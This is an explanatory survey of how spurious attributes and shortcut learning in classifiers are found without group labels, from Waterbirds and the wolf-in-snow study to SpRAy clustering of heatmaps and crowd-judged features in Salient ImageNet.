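# Finding spurious attributes in data without labels: recognition by eye, automated search, and signals people cannot perceive

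## What is a spurious attribute, and what does it mean to find one without labels?

A spurious attribute is a property of a machine-learning model's input that predicts the right answer in the training data but that people judge irrelevant to the task. The problem comes up mostly with classifiers, which are programs that take an input, such as a photograph, and return one of a fixed set of answers, called labels. A classifier learns from examples that people have already labelled. If most of the wolves in those examples stand in snow, it can get most of the wolves right by detecting snow. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) lists this case together with a model that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture. In both tasks the answer should depend on the shape of the animal, which is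 called the core feature. The snow and the tag are spurious attributes, and a model that relies on one of them has learned a shortcut.

The same failure goes by several other names, including simplicity bias and the Clever Hans effect. Hans was a horse that seemed to answer questions but was relying on the questioners' facial expressions, as Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) recount in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*. Many proposed remedies need data in which the attribute is already labeled for at least some examples. Such labels are rare in practice, and without them the attribute has to be found another way.

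### The Waterbirds dataset

The standard example is Waterbirds, a set of doctored bird photographs that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut each bird out of a picture from an existing collection and pasted it onto a new background, either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). They labeled seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, puffins and mallards, "waterbird" and every other species "landbird". The task is to tell the two kinds of bird apart. The team deliberately made the background a spurious attribute by putting 95% of the waterbirds in the training images on water and 95% of the landbirds on land.

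The images fall into four groups, one for each combination of label and background. A group is all the examples that share one label and one value of the spurious attribute, and a group label marks which group an example belongs to. *ExMap* (2024), a later paper that tested its method on these images, gives the size of each group. The last column of the table shows how a very crude rule would do if it answered "waterbird" when there is water behind the bird and "landbird" when there is land.

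| Group | Training images | Test images | Accuracy of the background rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 2,255 | 100% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 2,255 | 0% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 642 | 0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 642 | 100% |

The rule ignores the bird altogether. It still gets 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images right, which is 95.0%. (Answering "landbird" every time would get 76.8%.) The other 240 images are all wrong, and they make up the whole of two groups. An average hides this, so researchers also report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst:

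$$\min_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=y_i]$$

Here $f(x_i)$ is the model's answer for image $i$, $y_i$ is the correct label and $n_g$ is the number of images in group $g$. For the background rule it is 0.

Ordinary training minimises the average error over all training examples, regardless of group. This average is $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell(f(x_i),y_i)$, where $\ell$ measures how wrong a single answer is, and the papers call minimising it empirical risk minimisation. Every image counts the same, so the 56 waterbirds on land carry about 1.2% of the weight. Once a model can use the background, learning about the birds themselves lowers the average error only slightly.

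A real network does better than the crude rule, though how much better depends on the training. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image model until it classified every training image correctly, in all four groups. On new images it averaged 97.3%, with 60.0% in the worst group. So the gap didn't show in the training data at all, and anyone who had gone looking for mistakes there would have found none. When they stopped training early instead, the average was 93.8% and the worst group got 6.7%, which is close to what the background rule would score. (They weight these averages by the group sizes in the training data. The test set itself is balanced, and a plain average over it would put the background rule at exactly 50%.)

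The 60.0% figure may overstate the effect of the shortcut. In *MaskTune*, Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022) found landbirds that the dataset had mislabelled as waterbirds, and background photographs that already had other birds in them. After they fixed both problems, ordinary training reached 80.8% in the worst group, which suggests that a fair part of the apparent shortcut came from these errors. But *ExMap* gives 76.8% for ordinary training on the original images in one of its comparisons, so training details probably account for some of the difference too.

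An attribute can also predict the label without the model using it. *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on text classifiers, distinguishes correlation in the data from reliance by the model. It counts a label $y$ and an attribute value $a$ as correlated when $P(Y=y\mid A=a)\neq P(Y=y)$, that is, when knowing the attribute changes the probability of the label. In Waterbirds, 23% of all training images show a waterbird, compared with 85% of those with a water background, so the background meets this definition. Webbed feet would meet it too, because the definition doesn't consider whether an attribute is relevant to the label. The direct way to test whether a particular model relies on the background is to change the input. *ExMap* reports that removing the backgrounds from the test images lowered the ordinarily trained model's accuracy from 98.1% to 44.2%.

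A spurious attribute matters most once its correlation with the label breaks. The background rule's 95% accuracy lasts only while the backgrounds keep their proportions. If each kind of bird appeared equally often on land and on water, the rule would do no better than chance. Testing doesn't reveal this in advance, because people usually make the test set by holding back part of the same collection, which has the same correlation. Delzer and Bender point out that accuracy therefore looks high throughout development and drops when the model is used in new surroundings. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites pneumonia detectors that relied on metal tokens that were visible in chest X-rays and differed from one hospital to the next. The tokens predict pneumonia only because some hospitals see more of it than others. A model that relies on them has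 learned little about lungs, so it may fail at a hospital with different tokens.

### Two meanings of "without labels"

"Without labels" means without annotations of the spurious attribute. The classifier still has labels for the classes it learns to predict. In Waterbirds, for example, every image is labeled as waterbird or landbird. Papers use "without labels" for two quite different situations.

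Sometimes researchers know what the attribute is but nobody has marked it on each example. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) describes classifiers for toxic online comments that come to associate the mention of certain religions or ethnic groups with toxicity. To label the groups, someone would have to read every comment and note each identity it mentions, which is expensive. The paper's method needs no group labels on the training examples, but the researchers found that it still needs them on a much smaller validation set, which they use to tune its settings. The method therefore reduces the labelling work, but someone must still know which attribute to label.

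In the other situation, nobody knows what the attribute is. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, imagine an engineer who receives a finished model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays. She doesn't know that the model relies on a tag the hospital prints on its images. Paying for more annotation wouldn't help, because she couldn't tell the annotators what to look for. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, also distinguish known from unknown attributes and consider the unknown ones the more common problem. They note that a method for unknown attributes has to replace the missing knowledge with an assumption, for instance that the spurious attribute is whatever a model learns first.

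To score a method for finding unknown spurious attributes, researchers need to know the right answer, so they mostly test on datasets whose attribute they already know and withhold it from the method. Li and colleagues, for example, used four image and text tasks with known spurious correlations and one medical dataset. It is hard to see another way to run such tests, but a method that rediscovers the background in Waterbirds has found an attribute that a person could easily have spotted by looking at the images.

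### Visible, subtle and imperceptible attributes

How hard an unknown attribute is to find depends a good deal on whether people can see it. Some attributes are visible, such as a hospital tag on an X-ray, which anyone can see once it is pointed out. Others are subtle, meaning that people can see them but easily miss them. Adebayo and colleagues used the example of a slight blur in the image background, which they call "non-visible", a slightly too strong term. Still others are imperceptible, meaning that even trained people who are told to look cannot detect them. The best-known candidate is a patient's self-reported race. Models can predict it from X-rays, but *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) says that human experts are not generally thought able to do so.

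These grades describe people's eyesight and attention, not how easily a model picks up the attribute. To test whether a model relied on a signal, Adebayo and colleagues added the signal to images that the model had not assigned to the associated class. They called the model reliant only if more than 85% of those images then switched to that class. They easily trained models that met this threshold for the blur as well as for the tag.

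Not every attribute fits into one grade. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) studied encoders, models that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other programs to use. They found that those numbers reflect the type of camera and the JPEG compression as well as what the picture shows. Heavy compression leaves blocky patches that a careful viewer can spot, but most people probably can't identify the make of the camera, at least from a single photograph.

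### Noticing, naming and judging

Finding a spurious attribute involves three separate steps. First, a person or a program has to notice a pattern, for example that a model's mistakes are concentrated in one part of the data. Then a person has to identify what those examples have in common, and judge that it is irrelevant to the task.

For example, a researcher using Waterbirds without its group labels might run the model on new images and notice that it misclassifies an unusual number of waterbirds. She compares the failures side by side and sees trees behind nearly all of them. She reasons that a gull in a forest is still a gull, so the trees shouldn't affect the classification. When the spurious attribute is a background, these steps take perhaps a few seconds and feel like a single act.

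Noticing an attribute, naming it and judging whether it is spurious are separate tasks, and the first can be done without the other two. The method of Liu and colleagues trains one model, collects the examples it gets wrong and gives them extra weight when training another. This is a form of noticing that doesn't involve naming or judging an attribute, and the collection may well include images that are merely difficult or mislabeled. A person can also notice failures that clearly belong together without knowing what connects them.

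Judging whether an attribute is spurious requires knowing the task. Adebayo and colleagues leave the judgment to domain experts, since it takes some medical knowledge to say that a hospital tag has no clinical bearing on a patient's age. Steinmann and colleagues add that an attribute can be spurious for one purpose and relevant for another. For someone who wants to sort birds by habitat, the background is relevant and the bird is a distraction. Researchers disagree about whether spuriousness could ever be determined from data alone.

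People who do the three jobs at a glance work the way Justice Potter Stewart of the US Supreme Court did in 1964. Ohio had charged Nico Jacobellis with obscenity for showing Louis Malle's French film *Les Amants*. Stewart held that only hard-core pornography should count as obscene, and conceded that he might never be able to define it. MTSU's *Jacobellis v. Ohio*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of the First Amendment, recounts that he wrote, "But I know it when I see it," and concluded that the film was not hard-core pornography.

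Recognition by eye is a common practice in machine learning, though the phrase is not a technical term. Someone looks at examples, clusters of similar images, or heatmaps (pictures marking the parts of an input that, according to an explanation method, influenced the prediction) and judges that a feature doesn't belong, often without being able to state a general rule. The person must be able to see the feature and know enough to object to it. A radiologist may never notice a faint blur, while an engineer with no medical training may notice the metal token on every chest X-ray but take it for part of the examination.

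## Can the data alone show that a correlation is spurious?

Data can't show that a correlation is spurious without a further assumption. We can measure how strongly an attribute correlates with the label and how quickly a model learns it during training. But a core feature can correlate just as strongly and be learned just as quickly, so these measurements don't determine which attributes are spurious.

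### Two features that no procedure can tell apart

Suppose a table lists a large number of birds, half of them waterbirds and half landbirds. Besides the label, each row has two yes-or-no columns. One records whether the bird has webbed feet and the other whether there is water behind it, but someone has deleted the headings. Each column matches the label in 90% of the rows, where "yes" counts as a match for "waterbird". The columns are also independent given the label, which means that among birds of one kind, knowing one column doesn't help to predict the other. The rows then divide like this:

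| First column | Second column | Share of rows |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the label | Matches the label | 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% |
| Matches the label | Doesn't match | 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% |
| Doesn't match | Matches the label | 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% |
| Doesn't match | Doesn't match | 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% |

Swapping the two columns only exchanges the two 9% shares, so the joint distribution stays as it was:

$$P(Y=y,\,A=a,\,B=b)=P(Y=y,\,A=b,\,B=a)$$

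Here $Y$ is the label and $A$ and $B$ are the columns. Suppose the first column is the feet in one world and the water in another. Both worlds produce any given table with the same probability, so a procedure that uses only the table must behave the same way in both. If it picks the first column as the core feature with probability $p$, it is right with probability $p$ in the first world and $1-p$ in the second. Its average accuracy is one half, the same as a coin toss. More rows would only make the estimates of the four shares more precise, and those shares are identical in both worlds.

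Guessing at causes doesn't show which feature is spurious either. The first feature may cause the label, which causes the second; the second may cause the label, which causes the first; or the label may cause both. In all three cases the features are independent given the label, and all three fit the table.

Accuracy does not show which column is spurious either. A classifier that uses only one of the columns gets 90% right, whichever column it uses. The best classifier that uses both also gets 90%, because it is right in the 81% of rows where both columns match the label and guesses correctly in half of the 18% where the columns disagree. The classifiers' accuracies differ only on new photographs in which the background no longer goes with the label as it did in the table.

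### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found the same ambiguity in full-sized systems. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Nothing in the procedure favors one of these models over the others, so the one it returns depends on arbitrary choices.

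To test this, they trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Pixelation isn't a spurious attribute, so this shows only that models with nearly equal scores can differ in ways the ordinary test doesn't measure.

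Their experiment with language models bears more directly on the question. The models scored how similar two sentences are, and the team compared the score for "a doctor is walking" and "a woman is walking" with the score for "a doctor is walking" and "a man is walking". They did this for a range of professions and measured how well the gap between the two scores correlated with the actual share of women in each job in the United States. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across training runs that differed only in their seeds, so how much a model relied on gender depended partly on the seed. On the ordinary test, the models' agreement with human ratings stayed between 0.87 and 0.90.

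D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from cases in which using the shortcut makes a model more accurate on the training data. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the picture doesn't show, so a model that ignored the ink would lose accuracy.

### When one feature is stronger or easier

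The two columns are exactly equal in strength, but real features rarely are. When two features differ in strength, a program can tell them apart, but it still needs a rule for deciding which is spurious.

Strength doesn't supply one. In Waterbirds the species fixes the label completely and the background matches it only 95% of the time, so the core feature is the stronger. *FiLoRA* (2026) reports the opposite pattern in a dataset of films labelled by genre. There, conspicuous features of appearance and setting had more mutual information with the genre than several features that were mostly core. (Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.)

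A more common but risky assumption is that the spurious attribute is the one a network finds easier to learn. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) repeats a definition of spurious features as "simpler" ones that fail to carry over to new settings, but in its own experiment the spurious feature was not always the dominant one. The task was to recognise handwritten digits, with an added pixel as the spurious attribute. Stochastic gradient descent, the classic training method, favours whichever feature is dominant. This helped while the pixel was faint, because the digit was dominant. As the pixel got brighter, the preference began to hurt, and Muon, a newer method that learns features more evenly, did better.

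The assumption that networks learn the spurious feature first holds in the usual benchmarks, but it may not hold for spurious attributes in general. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, measured a feature's complexity by how long a network takes to learn it, and found that the spurious features in common test datasets are much simpler than the core features. They then built artificial data in which the two were closer in complexity. Networks learned both at the same time, and algorithms that rely on the spurious feature being learned first mostly failed to pick out the examples where that feature predicts the wrong label.

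### The formal result

*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proves a formal version of the argument. The theorem concerns data pooled from several environments, such as different hospitals or years, without a record of which example came from where. A feature is invariant if its relation to the label is the same in every environment, and the paper takes the direct causes of the label to be the invariant features.

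Their worked example has two features of unequal strength. The data come half from one environment and half from another, and in the pooled data the first feature matches the label 75% of the time and the second 85%. Two quite different histories lead to these figures:

| | First feature matches the label | Second feature matches the label |
|---|---|---|
| First feature is invariant | 75% in both environments | 80% in one, 90% in the other |
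| Second feature is invariant | 80% in one, 70% in the other | 85% in both environments |

The pooled data have the same joint distribution whichever feature's match rate varies between environments, with both features matching the label in 63.75% of examples and neither in 3.75%. Environment labels make it obvious which rate varies, but nothing in the pooled data shows it.

The team also represented both histories with image datasets. The first is an existing benchmark in which the shape of a handwritten digit is the core feature and its colour is spurious. The second reverses these roles. They then tested on images where the spurious attribute matched the label only 10% of the time.

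| Method | Environment labels | Test accuracy, shape is core | Test accuracy, colour is core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Environment inference | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Environment inference guesses the missing environment labels with the help of an ordinarily trained model, on the assumption that this model has learned the spurious attribute. When the assumption was false, the method did far worse than ordinary training. Invariant risk minimisation, which looks for features that support the same classifier in every environment, handled both datasets, but it had the labels. (It may seem perverse to treat the colour of a digit as the point of the task. That impression comes from knowing what people usually want from pictures of digits.)

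The theorem extends the example to any pooled distribution of this kind in which the spurious features are related to the label. For any such distribution there is a second history that produces the same data but counts a formerly spurious feature among the invariant ones. With one core feature $X_v$ and spurious features $X_s$, the proof rewrites the distribution as

$$P(X_v,X_s,Y)=P(X_s)\,P(Y\mid X_s)\,P(X_v\mid Y,X_s)$$

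Read from left to right, the right-hand side describes a process that draws the spurious features first, then the label given those features, then the old core feature given both. The data have the same distribution as before, but the spurious features are now in the position of causes. If there are several core features, the proof demotes one and keeps the rest.

So no method can identify the invariant features for every possible history from inputs and labels alone. A method can still succeed on a particular dataset if its assumptions hold there, which Lin and colleagues think is why existing methods do well in their own tests. Their definition fits some tasks awkwardly, since in a chest X-ray the disease causes the shadow on the lung, not the reverse. But the two-column argument applies whichever way the causation runs.

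### What extra information can settle it

Environment labels are one remedy. Lin and colleagues offer a weaker one, an additional variable $Z$ recorded with each example, such as the time, the place or other details about a photograph. Their method uses $Z$ to divide the data into environments, and they prove that it finds the invariant features under two conditions, along with some technical assumptions. Write $H$ for the uncertainty that remains about the label, and $\rho(Z)$ for a division based on $Z$:

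$$H(Y\mid X_v,\rho(Z))=H(Y\mid X_v)\quad\text{for every }\rho$$

$$H(Y\mid X_s^k)-H(Y\mid X_s^k,\rho(Z))\ge C>0\quad\text{for some }\rho\text{, for each spurious feature }X_s^k$$

The first condition means that once the core features are known, $Z$ provides no further information about the label. The second means that for each spurious feature, the relation between that feature and the label changes under at least one division. Both conditions are also necessary for the method. An unrestricted division computed from the inputs and labels violates the first.

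One test was to tell whether a celebrity was smiling, with gender as the spurious attribute. The method had no gender labels but could use seven other annotations, such as "young" and "eyeglasses". Its accuracy in the worst test setting was 67.3%, compared with 47.6% for ordinary training and 75.0% for invariant risk minimisation with the gender labels. With only one of the seven annotations, it gave no improvement. The choice of variable also mattered in a satellite-image task, where location worked better than climate. Lin and colleagues explain that climate carries information about the type of land cover, which is the label.

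Anyone using $Z$ therefore has to know beforehand how it relates to the label. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) objects that such variables are often unavailable for graph data, and that nobody can verify the conditions without making more assumptions. The objection seems right, although people can at least discuss an assumption about dates or locations.

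Even true environment labels may not be enough to show that a correlation is spurious. If every hospital used the same tag for the same kinds of patients, comparing hospitals would never show that the tag was spurious. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, prove a version of this for a simplified statistical model. They use $\gamma$ to measure how much the spurious features differ between environments. When $\gamma$ is zero, even unlimited data can fail to determine which features are spurious. When $\gamma$ is above zero, in one well-behaved case, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to $1/\gamma^2$, so halving $\gamma$ quadruples the data required. Data from a few very different hospitals can therefore be more useful than data from many similar ones. They also construct cases in which the data do determine the answer but no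 efficient algorithm can find it, provided that a related search problem is as hard as they assume.

### Four criteria for "spurious"

All of this assumes there is a fact about which feature is the core one. In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that isn't causal, but machine-learning researchers often mean something else. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, studied 65 papers and found four criteria in use. To show how far these can depart from the statistical meaning, they give the example of the height of the tides and the brightness of the night, which both follow the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, but one can still be used to predict the other well.

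The first criterion, relevance, requires a model to use only what bears on the task. Bell and Wang discuss a photograph of a person holding a fish, from a collection that allows one label per image. The label is "tench", so the person counts as irrelevant, but only because "angler" isn't on the list of labels. Generalisability requires a correlation to hold in new data. No correlation holds in all conceivable data, so researchers have to decide which new data matter, and the papers rarely specify them.

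The human-likeness criterion requires a model to use the cues a person would use. Applying it depends on a good account of how people do the task, and it is in some tension with the aim of building systems that outperform them. The last criterion, harmfulness, rules out correlations that lead to unfair or damaging results.

The metal token in a chest X-ray fails, or at least could fail, all four tests. Other correlations pass some tests and fail others. Bell and Wang note that online comments mentioning certain minorities are more often toxic, because those groups attract abuse, and that this correlation is stable. The correlation therefore passes the generalisability test, but a filter that relies on it will block harmless comments by and about members of those groups.

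*Deep neural networks can predict mortality from 12-lead electrocardiogram voltage data* (2019) describes a network that predicts whether a patient will die within a year from an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Its predictions added information even when physicians had read the recording as normal. Three cardiologists studied 240 paired examples, marked to show who had died and who had lived, and generally still couldn't see the patterns. The signal is spurious by the standard of human-likeness, but its relevance is hard to judge because nobody can name what the network detects. Whether it generalises has to be tested on new patients.

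*How AI drives innovation in cardiovascular medicine* reviews work on atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that comes and goes. An algorithm looked for signs of it in recordings made while the heart was beating normally. In a later trial, about 1,000 patients wore heart monitors for up to 30 days. The monitors detected the condition in 7.6% of the patients the algorithm had rated high-risk and 1.6% of those it had rated low-risk. This is good evidence that the signal is medically real, so it would be a mistake to call it spurious because a doctor wouldn't have used it.

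### What the human eye contributes

In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) informally define a spurious correlation as a model's dependence on something "an analyst thinks shouldn't matter", and they write that such correlations have "a know-it-when-you-see-it character". Their formal version requires $f(X(z))=f(X(z'))$, meaning that the model $f$ must give the same answer whichever value the attribute takes, with everything else fixed. But the analyst has to choose the attribute before anyone can apply the formula.

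That choice can be difficult. In one of their examples, a program predicts how many "helpful" votes a product review will get. Changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" changes the prediction, which looks like a fault. But part of the link between sentiment and votes may be legitimate, because enthusiastic customers may write longer and more detailed reviews, which are more helpful.

Once someone restores the headings on the two columns of birds, "webbed feet" and "water behind the bird", a person can pick the core feature without looking at more rows. She knows that a bird keeps its feet when it leaves the water, and this tells her about photographs that aren't in the table. Looking at pictures works the same way, except that she has to supply the headings herself by recognising what the examples share. The cardiologists knew a great deal about hearts, but they couldn't apply that knowledge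 to a pattern they couldn't see.

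## How do people find spurious attributes by looking, and why does it work for backgrounds?

The simplest way to look for a spurious attribute is to browse the data, especially the examples a model gets wrong. This takes no special tools, but it often fails. For example, one collection of newsgroup posts contains headers and authors' names that reveal the topic. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) cites an earlier study whose participants looked at many mistakes on these posts and still didn't notice the problem. A classifier trained to separate posts about Christianity from posts about atheism got 94.0% of new posts right, but only 57.3% of web pages on the same two subjects. When posts include these headers and names, the model makes few mistakes that could expose the problem.

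### Heatmaps and the wolf in the snow

The same paper introduced LIME, a method for explaining a single prediction. LIME hides different parts of the input, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. The explanation is the set of parts with the most weight in the simple model, and for a photograph it can look like a kind of heatmap.

To find out whether such explanations help people, the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They used 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. The researchers showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were correct. The two mistakes were a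 husky on snow, classified as a wolf, and a wolf without snow, classified as a husky.

| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |

The researchers planted the snow deliberately, although later papers list this classifier alongside shortcuts that models learned by accident. The study had no comparison group that just looked at the ten pictures twice, so a second look may account for some of the improvement. Still, fewer than half the students mentioned the snow at first, even though it is easy to see and the sample included one mistake of each kind.

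Explanations also helped people who knew nothing about machine learning. The researchers showed crowd workers (people paid online for small tasks) the words that most influenced the religion classifier and asked which ones it should ignore. After three rounds of about 3.6 minutes each, the retrained classifiers did much better on the web pages. The workers largely agreed on which words to remove. They removed about 200 words on average, and at least half of the workers picked 174 of those.

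### SpRAy: clustering the heatmaps

A heatmap explains only one prediction, and a large dataset has too many images for people to inspect a heatmap for each. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) proposed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the heatmaps into groups automatically and shows a person only the groups.

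Lapuschkin and colleagues used heatmaps to compare two classifiers, a deep neural network and an older type of model called a Fisher vector classifier, on a benchmark of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes. The two scored almost the same on horses, with 81.6% and 80.5% in average precision, a measure of how well a model ranks the horse pictures above the rest. But the network's heatmaps centred on the horse and rider, while the older model's centred on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a copyright tag. Cutting out the tag stopped the older model from recognising the horse, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the model's answer from "car" to "horse". The benchmark had been in use for almost a decade without anyone reporting the tags. The researchers suspect that people who checked the pictures missed the tags because they were looking at the horses.

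The heatmaps came from a technique called layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts with the model's output $f(x)$ and passes it backwards through the model, giving each unit a share in proportion to what that unit contributed. At the end every pixel $p$ has a relevance score $R_p$, and the scores add up to the output:

$$\sum_p R_p=f(x)$$

SpRAy then works as follows:

1. Compute a heatmap for every image in a class.
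2. Shrink the heatmaps to a common size, which was 20 × 20 in these tests.
3. Link each heatmap to the ones most similar to it, and divide the resulting network into clusters.
4. Estimate how many clusters are clearly separate, and show those to a person.

In its simplest form, the method makes the estimate in the last step by computing the eigenvalues of $L=D-W$. Here $W$ is a matrix with a 1 wherever two heatmaps are linked and a 0 elsewhere, and $D$ is a diagonal matrix that holds each heatmap's number of links. If the heatmaps fell into four clusters with no links between them, exactly four eigenvalues would be zero. Real clusters usually have a few links between them, so the estimate is the number of eigenvalues near zero before a jump.

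SpRAy found four clusters for the older model's horse pictures. In one, the model relied on the horse and rider, and in another, on hurdles and other riding equipment. In the other two, it relied on the tag, with upright pictures in one cluster and wide pictures in the other. Clustering the photographs themselves didn't separate the tagged pictures from the rest, presumably because the tag takes up so few pixels.

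SpRAy's more impressive find was a shortcut that, unlike the planted snow, nobody had expected. It was in the neural network, which had seemed the sound model of the two. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded each photograph by repeating the pixels at its edge. For aeroplanes this mostly produced plain blue borders, which the network had learned to use. The researchers had missed this when they went through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. SpRAy showed unusually distinct clusters for aeroplanes, and changing the type of border then strongly affected the network's answers.

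A follow-up, *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), scaled up the method and arranged the heatmaps on a two-dimensional map so people could look for clusters themselves.

### The 2026 reproduction

Delzer and Bender used five image tasks with known spurious attributes to test how well SpRAy can supply missing group labels. For four of the tasks, they built two versions of the data with 1,000 images each, one with two rare groups and one with a single rare group. Every rare group had 10 images. The fifth dataset, of ovarian follicles, was too small for this, so they left it unchanged.

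The table shows label accuracy, the share of images in each of SpRAy's groups that had the attribute value SpRAy assigned. Each range runs from the least to the most accurate group.

| Task | Spurious attribute | Two rare groups | One rare group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark or bright square | Brightness of the background | 81.8–100% | 98.4–100% |
| Smiling or not | Opacity of a watermark | 20.0–99.4% | No usable labels |
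| Healthy or cancerous tissue | Colour cast that differs by hospital | 72.7–99.6%, for cancerous tissue only | 64.5–99.8% |
| Blond or not | Gender | No usable labels | No usable labels |
| Early or growing follicle | Size of the follicle | 63.4–96.5% (original data) | – |

The high figures are mostly for large groups, which are easy to label correctly because nearly all the images in a class are alike. The rare groups matter more for correcting a shortcut. In the smiling task, SpRAy put 30 unsmiling faces in the group with a bold watermark, and only six belonged there.

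Background brightness was the easiest attribute to find because it is simple and conspicuous. The pictures show a small red square on a plain background, so changing the brightness affects most of the image in the same way. Delzer and Bender concluded that SpRAy needs heatmaps that are consistent within a group and clearly different between groups. It seems to matter less whether the heatmaps make sense to a person. Rather ugly heatmaps of the squares produced good clusters, while clear heatmaps of faces often didn't.

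The watermark was harder to find, though the original demonstration of SpRAy featured a tag in the corner of images. In the new test, every face had a watermark and only its opacity varied. Gender was even harder, because a model can detect it from many smaller cues, such as beards, hairstyles, makeup and chin shape.

Even these results took a lot of human help. Standard clustering programs almost never produced usable labels, so Delzer and Bender tried many settings and drew the clusters by hand on two-dimensional maps. They also knew which attribute they were looking for, and they doubt that someone without that knowledge would get the same results. However, groups of 10 images are a severe test, and SpRAy might do better with more images.

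In some of its failures, SpRAy may have found real spurious attributes that weren't the ones being scored. In the tissue images, it picked out a black bar that covered part of a few pictures. The bars happened to appear only on healthy tissue, so they predicted the label. In the hair-colour task, it often grouped faces by background colour, which may also have predicted the label.

### Salient ImageNet: judging features instead of pictures

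In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) had people judge a model's internal features. They used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes with about 1,300 training images each. The network they examined has 2,048 units just before its output, and each unit responds to some pattern in the picture. They chose a network trained to withstand small, deliberate changes to its input because the units of such networks tend to respond to things people can recognise.

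Nobody could check every unit for every class, so they ranked the units by importance. The importance of unit $j$ for class $i$ is

$$IV_{i,j}=\bar r_j(i)\,w_{i,j}$$

where $\bar r_j(i)$ is the unit's average activity on the images that the network assigns to the class, and $w_{i,j}$ is the weight with which the unit counts towards that class. They kept the top five units for each of 232 classes, which gave 1,160 pairs of a class and a unit.

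Five crowd workers judged each pair of class and feature. They saw the five images that activated the feature most, along with heatmaps and versions of the images altered to activate it even more. The altered versions help when a heatmap is ambiguous. For example, one heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and the altered image had more wires. The workers also read a definition of the class, then said whether the feature was part of the main object, a separate object or the background. A feature counted as spurious if most workers said it was a separate object or the background, which happened for 160 features in 93 classes.

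Singla and Feizi then extended these judgements to more images without having workers inspect each one. For each feature, they took the 65 images of the class that activated it most and assumed that the same thing activated it in all of them. To test this, they had workers compare the top five of the 65 with the bottom five. For 152 of the 160 spurious features, most workers agreed that the heatmaps marked the same thing. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) extended the work to all 1,000 classes and found 630 spurious features in 357 of them. The same check succeeded for 96.5% of core features but only 86.8% of spurious ones, so the spurious labels carried over less reliably.

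Researchers could use the labels to test other models by adding noise to selected parts of a picture. A standard network recognised drakes (male ducks) with 95.4% accuracy, but it depended far more on the surroundings than on the duck. Noise on core regions, such as the bird's head, lowered accuracy by at most 4.6 percentage points, compared with at least 41.5 points for noise on spurious regions, such as the water.

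### Spurious Features Everywhere: one person, 13 hours

With 2,048 units for 1,000 classes, many units have to serve several classes at once, and a class's top five may all respond to much the same thing. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, therefore looked at combinations of units, worked out separately for each class. A network's score for a class is the sum of what each unit contributes, plus a constant. They applied principal component analysis to these contributions, which finds the directions in which they vary most among the class's own training images. The score $f_k$ for class $k$ then becomes

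$$f_k(x)=\sum_l \alpha_l^{(k)}(x)+\text{constant}$$

where $\alpha_l^{(k)}(x)$ is the amount that component $l$ adds for image $x$. One of the components for "hummingbird" turned out to respond to bird feeders, which are plainly visible in 15% of the hummingbird training pictures.

To choose components for inspection, the team took the 128 that varied most in each class and made a synthetic picture for each by starting from plain grey and changing the pixels to increase that component. They kept the ten pictures that the network assigned to the class with the highest confidence. If one of these pictures shows a feeder and no bird, and the network classifies it as a hummingbird with high confidence, the feeder alone is probably enough to produce that answer.

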